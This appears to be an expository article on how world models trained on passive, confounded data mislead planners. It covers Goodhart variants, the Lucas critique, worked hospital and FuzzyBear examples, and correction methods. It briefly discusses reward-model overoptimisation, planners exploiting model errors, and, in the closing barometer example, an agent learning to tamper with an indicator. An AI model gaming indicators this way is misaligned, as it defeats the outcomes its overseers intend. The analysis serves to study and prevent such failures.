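# Goodhart-style failure in learned world models: how passive data can mislead planning

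## Predicting what follows an action and choosing the action

A world model is a learned predictor that takes the current situation and a choice of actions and outputs the states, observations or rewards likely to follow. A planner is any procedure that uses a world model to compare actions, or sequences of actions, and picks the one with the best predicted results. Together, they let a robot or a driverless car test a manoeuvre in the model before trying it in the real world, where mistakes can do damage.

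Most of the data available for training such models are passive, meaning that somebody else chose the actions, often for reasons nobody recorded. Examples include driving logs, demonstrations, and internet video and text. In *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) expected builders of general world models to need passive data because recordings that label each action are scarce and costly. A model can predict passive data very well and still be a poor guide to action. It may have learned that an action is correlated with good outcomes even though the action does not cause them. A planner that relies on the model then picks that action, and the good outcome does not follow. This is a form of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics about regularities that break down once people rely on them to make decisions.

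### The model, the policy and the planner

Researchers usually describe the setting as a partially observable Markov decision process. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) develops the whole subject from this framework. At each moment the world has a state s, which contains everything about the present that affects the future. An agent observes the state, usually only in part, and takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r, a number that measures how well the step served the task. For a driverless car, the state includes the speeds of nearby vehicles and a pedestrian behind a parked van, whom the cameras may miss. The car's policy π is the rule that maps its observations so far to an action, or to probabilities for several actions. A good policy has a high expected total reward.

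The term "world model" is used loosely, and Zhu notes that people apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models of dynamics. In the narrow sense that matters for planning, a world model is a function with adjustable parameters θ that approximates the probability of the next state and reward given the current state and action, p_θ(s′, r | s, a). In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) give three properties that distinguish it from predictors in general: its predictions depend on the action, one can run it for many steps by feeding each predicted state back in, and somebody uses its output to make decisions. Many recent systems predict a compressed summary of the scene instead of pixels, but the argument here does not depend on which they predict.

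The standard training method is maximum likelihood. An engineer collects recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and adjusts θ to maximize the sum of log p_θ(s′, r | s, a) over all the records. This makes the recorded outcomes as probable as possible under the model. Suppose the outcome is yes or no and the only input is the action. If "yes" followed an action in k of n records, and the model assigns it probability q, the likelihood is q^k (1 − q)^(n − k), which peaks at q = k/n, the recorded frequency. With enough records and enough flexibility, a large network that takes images as input also approaches the conditional frequencies in the data. The objective has no term for how the recorded actions were chosen.

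Planning starts once the model is trained. The planner rolls the model forward for some number of steps under a candidate policy and adds up the predicted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. It does the same for other candidates and chooses the one with the largest expected total. Whether that choice is good depends on the real world. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), which concerns video models used for planning, scores a planner by its regret, which is the expected utility of the best available action minus that of the action the planner chose, both based on what would really happen.

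One formula connects the training data with the plan. Write h for what the model receives about the situation and y for the outcome. The records follow a joint distribution of actions and outcomes, and it splits into two factors:

p(a, y | h) = p(a | h) × p(y | h, a)

The factor p(a | h), called the behaviour policy, describes how the people in the data chose their actions. The learner often does not know it. The world model learns the other factor, p(y | h, a). A planner replaces p(a | h) with its own choice of action and keeps p(y | h, a), so the plan is reliable only to the extent that p(y | h, a) still holds after the replacement.

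### Observing an action and setting it

The observational conditional p(y | a) is the probability of outcome y among the cases in which the action was a. The interventional distribution p(y | do(a)) is the probability of y when someone sets the action to a, so that the action carries no information about what came before it. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) place the two quantities on the lower two levels of Pearl's three-level hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. Their example of doing is a driver who wonders whether braking hard will avoid an accident. Imagining would be wondering afterwards whether the hard braking prevented one. A driving log belongs to the level of seeing. Hard braking may well be correlated with collisions in the log, but it would be a mistake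 to conclude that gentler braking is safer, because people brake hard when they are about to hit something.

Planning needs p(y | do(a)), while maximum likelihood on passive data estimates p(y | a). According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), the two are equal when the model takes the full state and the action as inputs and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. An ordinary predictor can then learn the correct interventional distribution without causal methods, provided the data cover the relevant actions and states. A randomised experiment rules out unobserved common causes because the action is chosen at random.

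Recent work on planning often assumes the equality. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* assumes "standard identifiability conditions" under which the conditional distribution of the video, given the scene and the action, equals the distribution that would result from setting the action. The assumption is reasonable when the researchers picked the actions themselves, or know that whoever picked them used only the recorded scene. It is much less safe for footage of people who could see and hear more than the camera did, and the footage alone cannot show whether it holds. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) instead defines the planner's model using do(a) from the outset, and warns that an observational predictor "is not automatically an interventional world model".

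A model can have low prediction error on logged data and still be wrong about the effects of actions. *Do-JEPA* (2026), which studies models that predict in a compressed internal space, attributes this to a mismatch between training, which fits what happened next in the logs, and planning, which requires predicting what would happen under a different action. In its synthetic benchmark, the model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where an action enters the scene. One synthetic benchmark cannot establish how common this is in practice, but it does show that accuracy on the logs is not proof that a model predicts the effects of actions correctly.

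### A hospital with accurate records

A hypothetical hospital has 100 patients, of whom 60 are recovering and 40 are ill. The doctors can tell which is which, and they discharge 90% of the recovering patients and 10% of the ill ones. A recovering patient has a 95% chance of being well a week later, at home or in hospital. An ill patient has a 50% chance in hospital and a 20% chance at home. The expected numbers are as follows.

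| | Discharged | Well a week later | Kept in | Well a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering (60) | 54 | 51.3 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Ill (40) | 4 | 0.8 | 36 | 18.0 |
| All (100) | 58 | 52.1 (90%) | 42 | 23.7 (56%) |

Suppose the records contain only the decision and the outcome. A model fit by maximum likelihood will correctly predict that 90% of discharged patients and 56% of those who stay are well a week later. A planner compares the two numbers and discharges everyone. Of every 100 patients, 57 of the recovering and 8 of the ill are then well, for a total of 65%. Keeping everyone in would have given 57 and 20, or 77%, so the regret is 12 percentage points. The plan is also worse than what the doctors were already doing, since their mixture of decisions left 75.8% of patients well.

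The model has made no error that a test on similar records could catch. Bring in another thousand patients under the same doctors, and about 90% of those discharged will again be well. The trouble lies in who gets discharged. Of the 58 patients sent home, 54 were recovering, or 93%, against 60% of the patients as a whole. With c for a patient's condition, the two quantities differ only in how they weight it:

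p(y | a) = Σ_c p(y | a, c) p(c | a)

p(y | do(a)) = Σ_c p(y | a, c) p(c)

For discharge, the upper line gives 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.20 = 0.90, and the lower line gives 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65. The lines agree if the doctors decide without regard to condition, because p(c | a) then equals p(c). They also agree if condition makes no difference to the outcome. If the charts had recorded the condition, a model with the charts as input would have learned the true figures for each group, and the planner would have kept the ill patients in hospital. Statisticians use the term "adjustment" for averaging over a recorded confounder, as the lower line does.

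Two features of the example carry over to much larger systems. First, the planner got the sign of the effect wrong. Going home early does nothing for the recovering patients and lowers the ill patients' chance of being well by 30 percentage points, yet in the records discharged patients do better than those who stayed by more than 30 points. Second, a system that only copied the doctors would have done less damage. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* contrasts planners with policies that generate a future typical of the recorded behaviour and then read off the action that goes with it. In the hospital, without the charts, such a policy amounts to discharging 58% of patients at random, and it leaves 70% of all patients well. The doctors did better because they knew whom to send home, and the planner did worse, at 65%, because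 it acted on the correlation in every case.

Once the new policy is in force, the hospital's records will show 65% of patients well after discharge, down from 90%. The earlier pattern was real, but it stopped holding when someone used it to make decisions.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Central banks had begun setting monetary targets in the early 1970s. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had been most steadily related to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was especially bad for the measure the bank had targeted. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the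 remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas anticipated much of what now troubles world models. He granted that the large econometric models of the day forecast well in the short term, but argued that this was no evidence for their simulations of untried policies. The equations summarise how people decide what to buy, what to invest and what wages to ask for. Those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so if the government changes its policy, people decide differently and the fitted equations no longer describe their behaviour. A famous case was the relation between inflation and unemployment, which some economists had treated as a set of options from which a government could choose. Lucas claimed little originality for the argument and found most of it in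 earlier economists, including Jakob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen.

Changing the hospital's discharge rule changes which patients go home but not how a given patient responds to discharge, whereas in Lucas's economy a change of policy also changes how people respond. A driverless car can face both kinds of change, since other drivers may learn how it behaves and adapt. In either case, a model passes every forecasting test under the old policy and fails under the new one.

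### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

"Goodhart's law" now covers several mechanisms that have little in common except a disappointing result. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their setup, a regulator cares about a goal but can only act on a metric, a measurable stand-in for it.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, then picking the cases with the highest metric also favors cases with large positive errors. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height helps, but the team will play less well than its height would lead one to expect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied learned scores for language model answers, shows that when goal and noise are independent and normally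 distributed, each extra point on the metric brings on average Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)) of a point on the goal, or half a point if the variances are equal. In this case, selecting harder on the metric still improves the goal on average, but by less than the metric rises.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes towards extreme values, where a relation that holds in the ordinary range may fail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so that the learned score favours length without limit, even though extra length stops helping beyond some point.

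In causal Goodhart, the regulator acts on something that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a person who tries to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. Similarly, if informative answers are both long and good, padding an answer makes it longer but no better, even at ordinary lengths.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with aims of its own. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as only supposedly historical, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so some people began to breed cobras.

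The discharge plan is an example of causal Goodhart failure, as Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction between selecting and intervening shows. An insurer who wants to find people likely to be well next week can pick the discharged patients from the hospital's list and be right nine times in ten, because the insurer only selects among cases and leaves the doctors' discharge decisions unchanged. The planner decides whom to discharge, which removes the reason discharge was a good sign. Relying on the same 90% figure therefore leads the planner to harmful decisions.

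How much harm the causal kind does depends on what the action actually does when the model's prediction is wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* expected the causal kind to look much like the regressional kind in its experiments, with some of the effort wasted. That fits padding, which is useless but fairly harmless. Discharge harms the ill patients, so the plan leaves them worse off than before. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds tend to appear in turn as optimisation grows stronger, with the regressional kind first and the causal kind next. They offer this as a rough rule, and the hospital is an exception, because the causal kind appeared there even though the planner did almost no optimisation and only picked the larger of two predicted values.

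Not everyone accepts the fourfold division. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness*, argues that every Goodhart failure is a mistake about a causal diagram, and sorts the mistakes by whether the agent got wrong which variables affect which (structure), by what formula (function), or with what random variation (randomness). Causal Goodhart then becomes an error of structure, and extremal Goodhart an error of function. This scheme is tidier, and Mateusz is right that an agent with the correct diagram, and the means to compute with it, would avoid all four failures. But the older categories mark a practical difference for a model that learns from passive data. More records of the same kind reduce noise, but even a million patients' records would only confirm the 90% and the 56% more precisely.

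### Where the errors come from

A world model fit to passive data can be wrong in four ways, three of them causal. The people who chose the recorded actions may have known something that the model's inputs leave out, as the doctors did. The model may predict the outcome from an indicator that the agent can change without changing the outcome. A sequence model, which generates actions and observations in a single stream, may treat its own action as evidence about the hidden circumstances in which a person would have taken it.

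The remaining way passive data can mislead a planner is closer to extremal Goodhart. The data may contain few failures and few alternatives to what the experts did, so the planner soon reaches actions the data doesn't cover. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a model can then learn to ignore actions. If people nearly always take the same action in a given state, the model can fit the data just as well without using the action, and it ends up predicting what usually happens next, whatever action the planner proposes.

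Although search adds no error to the model, a planner that compares thousands of candidates tends to choose one whose value the model overestimates. The overestimate may come from chance in a noisy estimate, which is regressional Goodhart, or from any of the faults above. Researchers call the result model exploitation when the chosen policy performs better in the model but worse in the real world.

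## When hidden information chose the recorded actions

The planner in the hospital example failed because the doctors had seen something that the records left out. In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) mention this medical case in a footnote and analyse the same problem for artificial agents that plan several steps ahead. They study partial models, which predict the results of actions without access to everything the behaviour policy observed. A model that takes camera images as input has to generate an image for every step of a plan, which is slow, and most of the image is irrelevant to the decision. A partial model skips the images and predicts, for instance, only the reward.

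### FuzzyBear

In a small game called FuzzyBear, an agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability one half. It sees which bear it has met, then hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, -0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running. The partial model predicts the reward from the starting state and the two actions, such as "visit forest, hug", but its input does not include which bear the agent met.

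Write s for the bear, a for the second action and π(a | s) for the behaviour policy. Among the records in which the agent visited the forest and then took action a, the reward has the distribution

p(r | forest, a) = Σ_s p(s | forest, a) p(r | s, a)

and maximum likelihood training converges to it. The first factor is the probability that the bear was of kind s, given the action. Bayes' rule turns it into

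p(s | forest, a) = p(s | forest) π(a | s) / Σ_s′ p(s′ | forest) π(a | s′)

The behaviour policy is therefore part of what the model learns. A planner is about to replace that policy, so it needs a quantity without π in it:

p(r | forest, do(a)) = Σ_s p(s | forest) p(r | s, a)

Suppose the agent that collected the data hugged 95% of the teddies and 5% of the grizzlies. Then 95% of the hugged bears were teddies, and the model predicts a reward of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925 for "visit forest, hug". An agent that hugs every bear it meets earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

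A second version of the game, AvoidFuzzyBear, adds the option of staying home for a reward of 0.6. The planner goes to the forest because it predicts a reward of 0.925 there. If it sticks to its plan, it earns 0.25 on average. If it looks at the bear first and then chooses well, it averages 0.5, which is the highest average possible in the forest but still less than the reward for staying home.

The correct figure of 0.25 applies only to a fixed sequence of actions and ignores the agent's chance to look. If staying home gave a reward of 0.4, a planner that compared only fixed sequences would stay home and miss the 0.5 it could get by looking. A good repair should remove the bias and also let the planner evaluate policies that react to what the agent sees.

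### Why neither more data nor better data helps

As in the hospital, more records only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. A cleverer algorithm could not extract the right answer from them either, as a second forest shows. In this forest, 95% of the bears are friendly, and visitors cannot tell the bears apart, so they toss a coin to decide whether to hug. The records from both forests have the same frequencies: 47.5% hugs with a reward of 1, 2.5% hugs with a loss of 0.5, and 50% escapes. In the second forest, 0.925 is the true value of hugging, and the agent ought to go. An algorithm that receives only actions and rewards must give the same advice for both forests, so it is wrong about one of them.

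*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* proves the general result with an even simpler pair of worlds. A demonstrator sees a hidden coin and always picks the action that matches it. In one world the outcome copies the action, and in the other it copies the coin. Both worlds produce the same data, with both actions equally common, but setting the action to 1 produces outcome 1 every time in the first world and only half the time in the second.

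The better the demonstrator, the more the model overestimates the value of hugging. If the demonstrator handles a share q of bears correctly, hugging teddies and running from grizzlies, the model predicts a value of 1.5q − 0.5 for hugging, while the true value stays at 0.25.

| Bears handled correctly | Average reward the demonstrator earns in the forest | Predicted reward for "visit forest, hug" | Planner's choice in AvoidFuzzyBear |
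|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | home |
| 70% | 0.275 | 0.55 | home |
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.70 | forest |
| 95% | 0.4625 | 0.925 | forest |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | forest |

The planner starts to go wrong once the demonstrator handles more than about 73% of the bears correctly. A more skilled demonstrator acts on the hidden information more consistently, so each action is a stronger sign of the circumstances in which it works.

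Rezende and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 500 randomly generated behaviour policies for FuzzyBear. For each policy, they calculated exactly which model unlimited data would produce and the apparent value of the best plan in that model. Better behaviour policies led to greater overestimates of that value. Bad policies led to the opposite error, because an agent that mostly hugs grizzlies produces data in which hugging looks worse than it is.

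### Experiments with trained models

The same paper also tested networks trained by gradient descent, comparing ordinary partial models with corrected ones that also receive the agent's intended action. On AvoidFuzzyBear, the planner was expectimax, a tree search that takes the maximum over the agent's choices and the average over chance events. With a search three levels deep, only the ordinary partial model failed, consistently sending the agent into the forest.

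In another test, the researchers trained a policy entirely on experience that the model simulated. The data came from an agent that visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there with probability 0.9. For these data, the formula above gives a predicted reward of 0.85 for hugging. With the ordinary model, the policy earned less than 0.6, although the model predicted more. With the corrected model, it earned the full 0.6, as predicted.

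Experiments in MiniPacman, a maze game with randomly moving ghosts, tested whether the problem arises outside an example built to show it. All the models learned from data produced by the same pretrained policy, so differences in exploration could not explain the results. The ordinary partial model led to visibly lower rewards, both with expectimax and with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play instead of examining them all. Monte Carlo tree search with the corrected model found a much better policy than the one that produced the data, so the correction did more than make the planner cautious.

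The last experiment used a three-dimensional T-shaped maze, with food placed at random in the left or right arm. The models received three frames from the entrance corridor, where the food is out of sight, and then generated what would follow. Food should appear in about half of these rollouts, as it did with the corrected model, but the ordinary model generated it too often. A trained agent turns towards food it can see, so in its records a left turn usually goes with food on the left. The ordinary model therefore generates food wherever the simulated agent goes. This optimism matters for planning because the model tends to predict success for actions that fail.

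### Which models are exposed

A model avoids this error if it generates each observation, feeds it back in, and conditions every later prediction on it. Rezende and colleagues show that such an autoregressive model predicts correctly for any new policy, provided it has learned its conditional distributions perfectly. Models that start from the current state and then receive only actions can make the error. They are still correct if the environment is deterministic, because observations then add no information, or if the simulated agent follows the same policy that produced the data.

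The guarantee for autoregressive models holds only if the agent chose its actions from the same observations that the model receives, which is rarely true of video of people. For example, if a driver reacted to a siren, a model that predicts every pixel of the dashcam video but receives no audio is still a partial model.

Predicting a compressed summary of the scene gives no protection either. In the synthetic benchmark of *Do-JEPA*, a hidden context gave several irrelevant variables a 0.95 correlation with the action during training. The researchers required one model to assign each action to a single variable, hoping it would choose the object acted on. In every test case it chose one of the irrelevant variables.

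MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning in a learned model, is of the exposed kind, but it did surprisingly well in the random environments. The search trees on AvoidFuzzyBear showed why. MuZero estimates a value for the position after each action. Its value for "visit forest" is correct, because the agent had no hidden information when it took that step, and this discourages the search from exploring the forest. A learned prior that favours the agent's usual actions has the same effect, unless visiting the forest is one of them. The inflated value appears only one step later, at "hug". Since MuZero averages over all the positions it has searched, the correct value loses its influence only after many simulations. Adding chance events to the tree also helped, because it made the search shallower. Two of these protections depend on limited search, so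 a larger computing budget weakens them.

Later studies of MuZero fit this account without confirming it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found larger errors in predicted value for action sequences that the behaviour policy was less likely to take. Confounding would produce that pattern, but so would a shortage of data on unusual actions. *λ-models* (2023) and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) identify a separate fault in the loss function, which can prevent MuZero from learning correct values in random environments even with a perfect model. A poor result in such an environment therefore does not establish confounding.

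### Adjusting for what the policy saw

The most direct repair is backdoor adjustment, which the hospital's charts would have allowed. It works with any recorded variable z that blocks every path by which hidden information influenced the action. In FuzzyBear, z is the bear, and averaging over the two kinds of bear gives the correct 0.25. The method also works if z instead blocks the hidden information's influence on the outcome.

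Adjusting for z requires two assumptions. The first is that z blocks the influence of the hidden information, and an approximate record of that information may help surprisingly little. Suppose the log contains a label from a blurry camera that names the bear correctly 80% of the time, while the demonstrator saw the bear clearly. Adjusting for the label lowers the predicted reward for hugging only from 0.925 to 0.86, because even among the bears labelled "grizzly", most of those the demonstrator hugged were teddies.

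The other assumption, called positivity, is that every action occurs at every value of z. If nobody ever hugged a grizzly, the records contain no average reward for doing so, but a neural network will still output a number. More records from the same demonstrators do not help.

A related formula, the frontdoor adjustment, applies when no such z exists but a recorded intermediate variable carries the whole effect of the action and is free of the hidden influence. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists both formulas as ways to recover the effects of actions from logged data. An engineer can also make the records imitate a new policy by weighting each by the ratio of the new policy's probability for the recorded action to the old policy's. This requires a new fit for every candidate policy, and the estimates become very noisy when the two policies differ much.

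### Recording the intended action

Rezende and colleagues noticed that when the data come from an artificial agent, engineers can create a suitable z themselves, because they know every step of the agent's computation. Any quantity will do if all the influence of the agent's internal state on its action passes through it. The simplest is the intended action. The agent picks an intention from what it sees, then carries it out with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts at random. The log records both the intention and the action, and the model learns to predict how likely each intention is and what follows from each pair of intention and action.

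With the demonstrator from before, who handles 95% of the bears correctly, the model learns these average rewards:

| Intention | If the agent hugs | If the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hug (half of visits) | 0.925 | 0 |
| Run (half of visits) | −0.425 | 0 |

Hugging regardless of the intention is worth the average of 0.925 and −0.425, which is the correct 0.25. The planner can also evaluate the policy "hug when the intention is to hug, otherwise run", which is worth 0.4625, exactly what the demonstrator earns. Both are below 0.6, so the planner stays home. If the demonstrator got 95% of the bears wrong, the planner could do the opposite of each intention and again earn 0.4625. The planner can use the intention as a signal about the bear without having to follow it. The agent may log other signals, such as the full list of action probabilities, which Rezende and colleagues used in the T-shaped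 maze. A richer signal allows better plans but is harder to predict.

The random deviations are essential because without them the agent never hugs when it intends to run, so no data would support the figure of −0.425. In the maze experiment, the agent's behaviour became more deterministic late in training, and the corrected model then began to generate too much food, much as the ordinary one had. Rezende and colleagues recommend keeping ε above zero. With enough data, the corrected model learns the same thing whatever the size of ε, whereas the ordinary model's value for hugging falls from 1.0 to 0.25 as a perfect demonstrator's actions become entirely random.

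The method still has two limits. The planner can evaluate only policies that depend on the starting state, the actions and the logged signals, and evaluating any other policy requires new data collected by running it. The method also requires access to the mechanism that chose the actions. This second limit is more serious for passive data such as last year's dashcam footage, because nobody can go back and log the drivers' intentions.

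### Randomising some of the actions

If the agent hugs or runs at random without regard to the bear, π(a | s) is the same for both bears and cancels out of the formula, leaving the correct 0.25. But agents acting at random seldom reach interesting states, so learning this way takes an enormous amount of data in a complex environment. Randomising only some of the actions is more practical.

Random actions help more if the log marks them. Suppose 10% of the demonstrator's decisions in the forest are made by coin toss. If the log marks those decisions, an engineer can fit the model to them alone and get a prediction of 0.25 from a tenth of the data. If it doesn't, the model's prediction falls only from 0.925 to 0.86, and about 48% of the decisions would have to be random before the planner stayed home.

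Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, tried partial randomisation in three simulated tasks that require several agents to coordinate, such as passing each other in a narrow corridor. They replaced a share σ of each expert's behaviour with random actions, trained world models on the resulting data, and tested the models' predictions on adversarial policies far from the demonstrations. Prediction error fell steadily as σ rose, by up to a factor of about 100 in the navigation task. Adding more demonstrations at a fixed σ made little difference.

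The result does not apply directly to the bears. Ghosh and colleagues assume that an agent's hidden intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions, which the model receives, so randomisation mainly adds combinations of actions that experts never produce. The hidden bear affects the reward directly, so a model of FuzzyBear would remain biased after the same randomisation unless the log marked the random actions.

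Randomising actions also has considerable drawbacks. The paper's error bound implies that the number of demonstrations needed grows as σ^(−n) for n agents acting independently, so with 10% random actions (σ = 0.1), four agents need a thousand times as many as one. Very strong randomisation also worsened results when the researchers altered the environment. They advise against uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer, since real cars, for example, could crash.

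A simulator allows a better method than randomisation. *Do-JEPA* saves the simulator's complete state, runs it forward once with the chosen action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing, and trains the model on the difference. Everything hidden is identical in both runs, so the difference is the effect of the action. This cut the error in predicted effects, measured in the model's compressed representation, by 28.4% compared with a model that received the same runs as separate examples. The method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, so it can't be used with recordings of the real world.

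### Inferring hidden information from proxies

Sometimes the hidden information leaves traces in the records. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) considers an intensive care unit where doctors know how frail a patient is but the charts do not mention it. Frailty persists, so it affects the patient's earlier measurements as well as the current ones. Each measurement is a proxy, or imperfect reading, of frailty, and two different proxies can be enough to remove frailty from the equations.

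Let Y_t be the charted state at time t and S_t the full state, meaning the chart plus the frailty. Arranged as matrices of probabilities, they satisfy

P(Y_t | Y_{t−1}, a) = P(Y_t | S_t, a) P(S_t | Y_{t−1}, a)

We can estimate the left side from the charts, but we can't estimate either factor on the right. But if the matrices have inverses, we can rearrange such equations so that every term with S_t cancels. This leaves a formula for the expected reward under a new policy that contains only charted quantities.

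The method needs an extra observation from before the first step to serve as the earlier proxy there. Its invertibility condition is also demanding, because different past observations must point to sufficiently different hidden states. If they barely do, the matrices are close to having no inverse, and inverting them turns small sampling errors into large ones. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos point out that the condition fails if the hidden context is redrawn independently at every step. This happens in FuzzyBear, where earlier visits carry no information about which bear comes next.

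The paper leaves a further difficulty unresolved. Its condition requires a matrix to have an inverse, and only a square matrix can have one, so the charted state would need as many possible values as the full state. The paper's simulation has four charted states and two levels of risk, which makes eight full states, so the condition as written cannot hold there. Richer observations, or several past measurements taken together, might supply the missing values.

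The correction also applies only to the reward. The model's transitions are still averages over the patients to whom the doctors gave each treatment, so they still depend on the behaviour policy. In the simulation, which was designed to illustrate the method, the corrected model predicted the patients' course more accurately from the second step onwards, but the policy based on it scored only about 1.4% higher than one based on the uncorrected model. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, extend the search for identifiable cases to continuous actions, such as doses, and apply their estimator to German family survey data.

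### Bounds when the effect cannot be identified

Without a recorded z, random actions or usable proxies, the data may still limit how good an action can be. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build on a simple observation. In the cases where the demonstrator took the action, the records contain the outcome. In the rest, the outcome of that action is unknown, but it cannot be worse than the lowest possible reward. For a single step this gives

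lower bound = p(a) × (average recorded reward after a) + (1 − p(a)) × (lowest possible reward)

In FuzzyBear the demonstrator hugs half the time, so the lower bound for hugging is 0.5 × 0.925 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.2125. Replacing −0.5, the lowest possible reward, with the highest gives an upper bound of 0.9625. The true value is 0.25, close to the lower bound. A planner that uses only the lower bound stays home, where the reward is a certain 0.6. For longer plans, the method also assumes the worst possible next state whenever the demonstrator's action differed from the planned one.

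The bound doesn't require knowing the hidden information, only the range of rewards, but it can be too wide to be useful. If the demonstrator took an action in 10% of cases, the lower bound for that action is an average that gives 90% of the weight to the worst possible reward. The method therefore favours actions that the demonstrator took often, whether or not they were good.

Li and colleagues tested the new method on twelve Atari games, masking part of the screen from the learner but not from the demonstrator. In Pong, for example, the demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. With the opponent masked, centre shots look better than they are. The new method averaged 1.04 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. A standard deep Q-network, which learns the values of actions directly, averaged 0.10 on the same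 kind of data.

That gap probably overstates the damage done by confounding. A standard network that played the masked games itself, and so had no confounded data, still scored only 0.13 in the million steps allowed. It began to improve after about three million. The main comparison also lacks an agent that only imitates the demonstrator, and a method that favours the demonstrator's frequent actions may owe part of its success to imitation.

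Narrower bounds require an assumption about how strongly the hidden information influenced the actions. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the marginal sensitivity model, in which an analyst picks Γ, the largest factor by which the hidden information could have raised or lowered the odds of an action. The paper derives the tightest bounds for the chosen Γ. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the bounds are narrow and collecting more informative data when they are wide.

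FuzzyBear shows the risk in that advice. An analyst who sets Γ at 2, allowing the odds to double or halve, gets a range of about 0.89 to 0.94 for hugging. This narrow range excludes the true value and leads the agent to the forest. The demonstrator's odds of hugging were 19 to 1 for a teddy, against 1 to 1 overall, and with Γ at 19 the lower bound drops to exactly 0.25. The planner would have stayed home for any Γ above about 9.7. The analyst can't determine the right Γ from the records, and has to choose it from knowledge of how the demonstrators worked. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a cautious rule for such cases, under which a new policy is adopted only if its lower bound clears a set threshold.

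Upper bounds are also useful if the agent will later be able to act for itself. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) computes them from confounded records and uses them to guide an agent's learning towards states that might be valuable. In AvoidFuzzyBear, the upper bound for hugging is above the 0.6 for staying home, so the records alone cannot rule out going to the forest. The agent could find out whether hugging is better than staying home by trying it a few dozen times without looking at the bear first.

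## When the agent acts on an indicator instead of a cause

In the hospital and the forest, hidden information influenced the recorded actions. A planner can also fail without this influence if its model relies on an indicator, which is a part of the state that predicts the outcome only because both have a common cause. For example, a barometer reading predicts the weather because air pressure affects both. Moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, but an agent that can move it may learn to do so.

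### The dog and the barometer

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) illustrates causal Goodhart with a small decision problem. A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. In each period the air pressure is high or low with equal probability, regardless of what it was before. The dog can't observe the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is correct 90% of the time. High pressure brings sun in the next period with probability 0.9, and low pressure brings rain with probability 0.9.

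The dog can go out with its coat, go out without it, wait for the next period, or press a button on the barometer that sets the next reading to high. Going out ends the episode. The reward is 8 for going out without the coat in the sun, 4 for going out with it in the rain, and −8 for wearing it in the sun or going without it in the rain. Waiting and pressing the button each give a reward of −1.

If nobody has touched the barometer, a high reading means sun with probability

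p(sun | high reading) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and going out without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12. After a low reading the probability of sun is 0.18, and the dog does best to take its coat if it goes out at once, which is worth 0.82 × 4 − 0.18 × 8 = 1.84. A press makes the next reading high whatever the pressure is, so the reading then carries no information:

p(sun | do(high reading)) = 0.5

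Going out without a coat after a press is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 0.

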